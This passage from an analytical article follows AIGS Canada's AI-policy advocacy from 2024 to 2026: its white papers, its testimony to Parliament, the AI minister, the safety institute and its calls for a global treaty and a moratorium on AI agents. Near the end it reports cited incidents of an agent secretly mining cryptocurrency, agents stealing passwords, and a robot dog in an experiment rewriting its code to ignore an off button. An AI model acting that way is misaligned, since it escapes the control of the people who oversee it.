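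Both networks deal with problems that existing systems already cause. When the institute opened, da Mota and Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, urged it to concentrate on the most severe dangers, such as loss of control, because countries can only address those together. They also wanted it to fund governance research, for instance on who should decide whether developers may build a dangerous system. AIGS Canada had asked for governance research too. The networks are only part of the institute's work, and any classified projects at the National Research Council would not be public.

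More money came with the national strategy the government announced on 4 June 2026 in *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026). Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* reports C$50 million to expand the institute, for work on emerging risks, technical research and transparent evaluations of AI models. If this is added to the original budget, the total is C$100 million, a fifth of what AIGS Canada wanted Ottawa to spend on safety and governance research in 2024.

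Testing models had been part of the institute's mandate since 2024, so the strategy funds more of its existing work. Baker McKenzie's *Canada federal government releases refreshed national AI strategy* presents the evaluations as a way to help Canadians know which systems are safe to use. That purpose is narrower than AIGS Canada's, because a system can be safe for its customers and still have dangerous capabilities that other people could misuse.

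### Advice to departments

AIGS Canada also answered consultations run by federal departments. The earliest was the industry department's consultation on the voluntary code for generative AI. AIGS Canada's *Our Work* lists this contribution but doesn't describe it. The code had 46 signatories by March 2025. *Preparing for the AI Crisis* (Tessari L'Allié, 2025), AIGS Canada's 2025 white paper, listed "volunteer codes easily ignored" among governments' half-measures.

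In September 2024 the group advised on the AI Compute Access Fund, the part of the 2024 budget that would help Canadian firms and researchers pay for computing power. *AIGS advises on AI Compute Allocation* (2024) describes safety research as an opportunity for the fund. AIGS Canada had already asked, in the June white paper, for more than 20% of the fund to go to research on the safety of frontier AI.

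The government designed the fund for a different purpose, to help small and medium-sized companies whose projects have a clear path to market. ISED's *AI Compute Access Fund* offers up to C$300 million and covers two-thirds of the cost of Canadian cloud computing and half the cost of foreign services. A 20% share would have come to C$60 million, more than the safety institute's original budget. AIGS Canada was one of many contributors. The department heard from more than 1,000 businesses, researchers and others, according to ISED's *Consultations on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Compute*.

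In January 2025 AIGS Canada commented on the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which sets rules for federal institutions that use automated systems to make decisions about people. *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls for mandatory safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The requirement would put the burden of proof on the institution that wants to use the system, just as nuclear power and aviation regulators put it on operators. AIGS Canada also asked for continuous monitoring, because a system that passes a check before launch may fail later.

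### Did Ottawa adopt the top recommendations?

AIGS Canada says on its website and on the cover of the 2025 white paper that the government adopted the top recommendations of its 2023 and 2024 papers. It does not name them in either place, but judging by the order in the papers, they are the central agency in the Privy Council Office and the Ministry of AI.

Mark Carney's government appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation in May 2025, just within the deadline AIGS Canada had set. AI was now represented in cabinet, as AIGS Canada had asked in its 2024 paper. But AIGS Canada had also wanted a ministry separate from the industry department, and ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing on the safety institute, lists Solomon as a minister within that department. Solomon is also responsible for the federal economic development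 agency for southern Ontario, so the conflict of interest that AIGS Canada had complained about remained. And because the AI and Data Act had died, there was no AI regulator to put in a new ministry.

The claim is harder to defend for 2023. AIGS Canada's 2025 paper lists the steps the federal government has taken, and an AI agency in the Privy Council Office is not among them. The paper also asked for a permanent task force on AGI chaired by the prime minister, which would have been an odd request if the government already had a strong centre for AI policy. The most generous reading is that AIGS Canada regards both recommendations as a single request to put somebody senior in charge of AI, which Solomon's appointment met, although Ottawa did not adopt the design AIGS Canada had proposed.

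AIGS Canada publicly called for a minister of AI a year before Carney named one, so its advocacy could have led to the appointment. But it has published nothing to show that Carney's advisers used its plan, and it says the new government was focused on using AI to strengthen the economy. That focus is a sufficient reason to appoint a minister for AI and "digital innovation", and it has little to do with AIGS Canada's reason for wanting one.

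The timing suggests that the safety institute had other causes. Champagne named the British and American institutes as models seven months before AIGS Canada included one in its plan. Bengio, who had far more standing with the government, supported the idea publicly and was beside Trudeau when he announced the money. CIGI also gave detailed advice early. In April 2024 Tech Policy Press published *A Welcome Voice for Canada on the Future of AI*, in which Cass-Beggs suggested that the institute bring together leading Canadian scientists and study governance as well as technology. He and da Mota later wrote that the launch included many features that experts, including CIGI, had recommended. AIGS Canada did not originate the idea, but it may have added to the general pressure for action on safety.

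Tessari L'Allié made a more modest claim to the House of Commons Industry committee in March 2026. Gabriel Ste-Marie of the Bloc Québécois read back four of the 2024 recommendations, starting with the central agency, and asked whether there had been any progress. Tessari L'Allié answered that there had been "some baby steps in the right direction", according to the official English version of the House record. He cited the creation of the safety institute and the AI minister's talks with industry, and added that most of the work still lay ahead.

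## From legislation to a crisis response and a global treaty, 2025–2026

When Bill C-27 died in January 2025, Tessari L'Allié put much of the blame on voters, who had said little about AI. MPs had asked him thoughtful questions, he said, but without public pressure the bill never became a priority. Three weeks later, AIGS Canada launched the Coalition for Responsible AI, a campaign to win public attention before that year's federal election.

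### The Coalition for Responsible AI

AIGS Canada supported the complaint with a count of questions asked in the House's question period during the last session of Parliament. It found 14 about AI and 141 about supply management, the quota system for dairy, poultry and eggs. In *AIGS launches new Coalition for Responsible AI* (2025), the group invited people and organisations affected by AI to join in pressing politicians for protection from the risks, help with the disruption and a fair share of the benefits.

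In *AI @ A Crossroads*, an interview for the magazine Vita, Nichol (2025) asked Tessari L'Allié which policies the coalition wanted. His list largely repeated the five requests of the 2024 white paper, with a new law banning dangerous systems in place of the AI and Data Act. He also said that a pause in AI development would have to be global, and that he had seen no workable proposal for enforcing one.

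AIGS Canada called the coalition a community of people and named no member organisations at the launch. By November 2025 it had paused the campaign to work on other projects. Its website gives no further reason and invites other organisations to help relaunch the campaign. A national campaign needs organisers in many places, and AIGS Canada had a team of seven.

### The case for a crisis response

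AIGS Canada released its third white paper, *Preparing for the AI Crisis*, on 21 October 2025 and submitted it to the government's consultation on a new national AI strategy. In its two earlier papers, the organization had asked Ottawa to pass the AI and Data Act. Tessari L'Allié now wanted the prime minister to treat AI as an emergency on the scale of COVID-19.

He argued that AGI could arrive in one to three years, because leading laboratories said so and recent progress made it believable. He admitted that nobody knew how many breakthroughs were still missing or whether progress would stay exponential. A chart in the paper puts AGI at 2027 and far more capable "superintelligence" at 2029, both with question marks. Governments might therefore have less than 18 months, until about April 2027, to put global solutions in place.

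This precautionary argument does not depend on AGI being likely by 2028, because a modest chance is enough to justify starting preparations that take years. It is a weaker reason to set aside other government business, since that work would certainly suffer while the date of AGI remains uncertain.

The paper describes five crises that could make one another worse. An AGI system might cause a disaster and resist shutdown, or terrorists might use such a system. States might attack their rivals to stop them from building AGI first. Mass job losses would cut income tax revenue just as more people needed help, and could lead to mortgage defaults. People who had lost their jobs, or who feared for their lives, might then protest in the streets or attack AI laboratories.

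Tessari L'Allié concluded that no country could protect itself alone and that "every responsible path forward on AI requires a global deal". He suggested the deal might be a set of shared principles, a central agency to build or govern AGI, or enforced limits on development, but did not choose among them. He expected the United States and China to join eventually because each risked losing control of its own systems and faced mass unemployment.

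That expectation is hard to reconcile with the paper's account of geopolitical conflict, in which the first country to build AGI might gain a decisive advantage and use it to stop everyone else. A government that believes it can control AGI has a reason to race rather than sign a treaty, so the case for a deal depends on persuading Washington and Beijing that they would lose control too.

Canada would act as a neutral broker. It was unlikely to build AGI first, it had a good reputation and plenty of AI talent, and its prime minister, Mark Carney, had worked through financial, pandemic and climate crises. But Canada is hardly neutral between the United States and China. Tessari L'Allié himself told MPs in January 2026 that Canada bought most of its computing power from American data centres and that losing access would greatly harm the economy.

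The paper asked for four actions by the third quarter of 2026:

1. Set up a permanent AGI task force, chaired by the prime minister, that involves key ministers, opposition leaders and premiers, and reassess the priority of projects that AGI could disrupt.
2. Start global talks, host a summit by early 2026 and fund research on governance.
3. Build resilience at home with Canadian computing power, plans for lost tax revenue, stronger infrastructure, labels on AI content and a ban on unacceptable capabilities.
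4. Consult Canadians across the country on the main decisions about AGI, and use the results in domestic and foreign policy.

### Creative work and present harms

Six days after the release, Tessari L'Allié presented the plan to the House heritage committee, which was studying AI's effects on the creative industries. The Canadian Media Producers Association told the same meeting that AI developers should get permission to use creative works, pay for them and disclose what they had used. According to the House of Commons transcript, Tessari L'Allié said in his opening statement that smarter systems would be able to learn from public-domain material and would make better work than people. He added that within a few years, AI might generate over 90% of what Canadians saw on their platforms. He did not respond directly to the association's points in that statement.

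If he is right, the licensing market that producers wanted would pay artists only as long as developers needed their work. He suggested using the creative industries to pilot support that other workers would need later. He also compared the committee's study to a December 2019 study of the first coronavirus outbreak in Wuhan, suggesting that the MPs had found an early sign of something much bigger.

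The ethics committee challenged this ranking of problems on 26 January 2026. Michael Barrett, a Conservative, asked what evidence justified urgent federal action. Tessari L'Allié mentioned chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves, scams, cyber-attacks and fewer jobs for young people. He said these harms needed attention but mattered mainly as warnings about future systems, and did not in themselves justify a whole-of-government response. Barrett answered that "we might first have to address these very real and serious challenges", referring to harms such as suicides and sexual deepfakes of children.

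Testimony in the next hour supported Barrett's point. Etienne Brisson, who founded the Human Line Project after a relative came to believe that ChatGPT was conscious, said the project had collected 300 cases of psychosis, with 82 hospitalisations and a dozen deaths. The people in these cases have already suffered, whereas the argument for a crisis response rests on forecasts. The collection cannot show how common the problem is or prove that chatbots caused every case.

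Tessari L'Allié thought that MPs could pursue both a treaty and domestic measures. He supported criminal penalties for people who make deepfakes, a duty on companies such as Google to take them down quickly, and more money for existing regulators. These measures would take little time or money away from a treaty. There is more conflict over the prime minister's attention, which AIGS Canada wanted on AGI at the expense of other files.

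Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois asked Tessari L'Allié why not negotiate a global ban if developers understood as little as 3% of how their systems worked. According to the House of Commons of Canada transcript, Tessari L'Allié said that if companies were building a dangerous nuclear technology in downtown Montreal, the government would send in the police without asking how to balance safety against other aims. He agreed that a global agreement could become a ban, or "could at least provide a break". A global pause, which had been one topic for the talks in the white paper, was now close to being their purpose.

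### Other advocates of a treaty

Several other witnesses asked for much the same. On 1 December 2025, eight weeks before Tessari L'Allié's appearance, the ethics committee heard from Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who lead the AI safety company Conjecture. Leahy asked Canada to negotiate an international ban on superintelligence and prevent its development on Canadian soil. He advises ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such a ban, and Alfour helped found it. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, made nearly identical requests in January. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, called for international agreements that countries could verify.

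Miotti also cited a precedent for Canadian leadership, the 1957 conference on nuclear disarmament that the Canadian industrialist Cyrus Eaton funded in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Miotti credited the series it began with influencing the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The example shows that a middle power can host useful talks without being neutral, but it also suggests that such talks may take far longer to produce results than the 18 months AIGS Canada thought the world might have. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, eleven years after the conference, and Gorbachev took office in 1985.

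In March 2026, David Duvenaud recommended to the industry committee that middle powers form a coalition, so that the United States and China would have to give its members a say. By June, the idea had spread beyond parliamentary committees. Nichols (2026) reported in *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* that experts and policymakers privately doubted that the United States was acting in good faith on AI safety, and that some thought Canada could lead a coalition without it.

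### From little new regulation to a moratorium

At the January hearing, the Liberal MP Gurbux Saini asked whether regulation helped or hindered innovation. Tessari L'Allié said that in the white paper "we don't openly call for much new regulation", because a good rule for today's AI might be out of date within a month. He recommended simple measures, such as labels and a ban on deepfakes, and better enforcement of existing law.

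Six weeks later, on 9 March, he told the industry committee that Canada needed "an immediate moratorium on the latest generation of AI agents". An agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as writing software, sending emails and making payments, instead of only answering questions. He also asked Ottawa to monitor agents on Canadian networks, prepare ways to shut down dangerous ones and rehearse for large attacks.

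The white paper repeated AIGS Canada's 2023 call to ban unacceptable capabilities, such as refusing shutdown or taking resources without instruction, so the change of principle was smaller than it looks. But his view of the technology had changed. In January he described several of these capabilities to MPs and said they were beginning to appear in tests. In March he said that systems with such capabilities had arrived, so a ban that had been a precaution would now apply to products people were using.

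He explained the change to Raquel Dancho, a Conservative, by saying that until recently "we had AI that could talk. We now have AI that can act." The underlying models had improved sharply since December, and new software such as OpenClaw let them control a computer. The improvement therefore began before the January hearing, where he had called current systems "relatively simple". Either he had not yet seen how much the new agents could do, or the incidents reported in the weeks between changed his mind.

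Those incidents support different conclusions. He said hackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into Mexican government systems and steal data on more than 100 million people. He also mentioned Chinese state hackers whom Anthropic had reported in November. Both cases are examples of misuse, because people chose the target and the AI system did much of the work.

His examples of lost control were an Alibaba agent that had mined cryptocurrency without its engineers' knowledge, agents that stole passwords or harassed developers, and a robot dog that had rewritten its own code to ignore an off button. The robot dog did this in an experiment by Palisade Research. Tessari L'Allié named no report for the Mexican or Alibaba cases, which he said had come to light within the previous week or so. As he described it, the Alibaba case fits AIGS Canada's definition of an unacceptable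 capability. None of the cases involved a system that people had permanently lost the power to stop, and he told Dancho that AI was "probably not there yet".

Duvenaud agreed with him about the long-term danger but was less worried about existing models. When Michael Guglielmin, a Conservative, asked whether safety mechanisms were adequate, Duvenaud said they were for now, because current models could not plan a takeover over a long period. He added that models that could might be only 6 to 18 months away. His answer supports urgent preparation more than an immediate ban.

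According to the House of Commons transcript, no MP asked about the moratorium, the largest request of the hearing. Tessari L'Allié did not say whether it would cover building, selling or using agents, or how long it would last. Dancho asked about the prime minister's task force, and Tessari L'Allié told her that AI was arguably "a bigger deal than COVID". Gabriel Ste-Marie of the Bloc Québécois proposed a special House committee to follow AI. Tessari L'Allié supported the idea, while Duvenaud doubted that it would change much.

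Whether the moratorium is consistent with the white paper depends on those details. The paper warns that "countries that pause unilaterally will be at the mercy of those who don't", and if the moratorium covered development, Canada would be pausing unilaterally. Tessari L'Allié said that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were willing to pause, but only if other companies did too, which is an argument for a global pause.

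A moratorium on selling and using agents in Canada is easier to defend. Canada is not close to building AGI, so it would give up some productivity but not its place in the race to build AGI, and it could show other countries how such a rule works. But the moratorium would not stop hackers abroad from using agents against Canadian hospitals or power grids. Protection against them would have to come mostly from the other measures he proposed, such as monitoring and emergency planning.

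### What Ottawa did instead

The government was moving away from a general AI law. In February, The Logic (2026) reported that Solomon had suggested he would not revive the old AI bill wholesale, and that the government's advisers disagreed about whether Canada needed new rules. Bill C-36 brought back the privacy reforms of Bill C-27 without the AI and Data Act, according to the AI Governance Tracker's *Timeline*. The new bill would regulate automated decision-making systems and create a commission for digital safety and data protection.

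The government's "AI for All" strategy of 4 June concentrated on getting people to use AI. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* aims to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. It treats safety chiefly as a way to earn the trust people need to adopt the technology. The government also promised every post-secondary student access to "trusted AI agents", three months after Tessari L'Allié had asked for a moratorium on the latest agents.

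The strategy includes measures similar to some of AIGS Canada's requests for resilience. The government promised more computing power under Canadian control, work on watermarks for AI-generated content, a certification programme for trustworthy products and more money for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. It also said it would work with leading AI companies and other countries against cyber and national security threats from advanced systems. The strategy's list of actions to protect Canadians contains no ban on dangerous capabilities. In *Canada’s AI strategy promises to protect citizens* (McLauchlan, 2026), critics said the strategy still lacked teeth.

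The consultation behind the strategy drew more than 11,000 submissions but was shorter and narrower than the national conversation AIGS Canada wanted. The Centre for Free Expression's *CFE joins call for Carney government to implement better consultation* (2025) describes an open letter in which the Centre and 40 other organisations objected to a 30-day "national sprint". They asked for three more months and a more representative task force.

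Ottawa came closer to AIGS Canada's position in its diplomacy. In mid-September 2026 the heads of some of the largest AI companies called for action on the risks, which US President Donald Trump vehemently opposed (Karadeglija, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*, 2026). Within days Solomon said he had talked to foreign counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation (BNN Bloomberg, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 22 September Canada joined 19 other countries in a statement at the United Nations asking for stronger oversight, while the United States rejected regulation. The company heads' warnings are a more obvious prompt for this activity than a white paper from the year before.

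Carney took the subject further in November with the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), which commits Canada to a "common responsibility" for advanced AI that is safe, secure and widely available. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere also joined, Nichols (2026) reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The declaration is a statement of shared principles, the mildest of the global deals the white paper describes.

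On 17 November Carney met Chinese President Xi Jinping, and the next day called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk". He proposed ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. The leaders agreed to strengthen cooperation, but the Canadian summary of their meeting included no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026).

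### Deadlines and forecasts

The deadline for a Canadian summit was the first to pass. In March 2026 Tessari L'Allié was still asking Ottawa to convene global talks. Diplomacy followed half a year later, mostly at meetings that other countries or the United Nations hosted. The third quarter ended without any public sign of an AGI task force chaired by Carney. The strategy partly met the request for resilience, and the consultation did less to meet the request for a national conversation.

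It is unclear whether any parliamentary committee will take up AIGS Canada's proposals. The Senate's social affairs committee is studying AI's risks and benefits and must submit its final report by 31 December 2026. AIGS Canada appears to have made no prominent public statement since the March hearing, even about diplomacy similar to what it had asked for.

Its forecasts are harder to assess. The white paper's range for AGI runs to October 2028. In March 2026 Tessari L'Allié gave a narrower estimate, saying that systems able to do every economic task a person can were probably 6 to 18 months away. By December the early end of that range had passed and AI still could not do every job, but the late end was September 2027. His political forecasts have had mixed results. He told the ethics committee in January that the Trump administration was unlikely to lead international talks, and in September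 the administration opposed regulation outright. He also expected the danger to push the United States and China towards a treaty. By December 2026 neither the United States nor China had signed one, though China had agreed to talk more with Canada.
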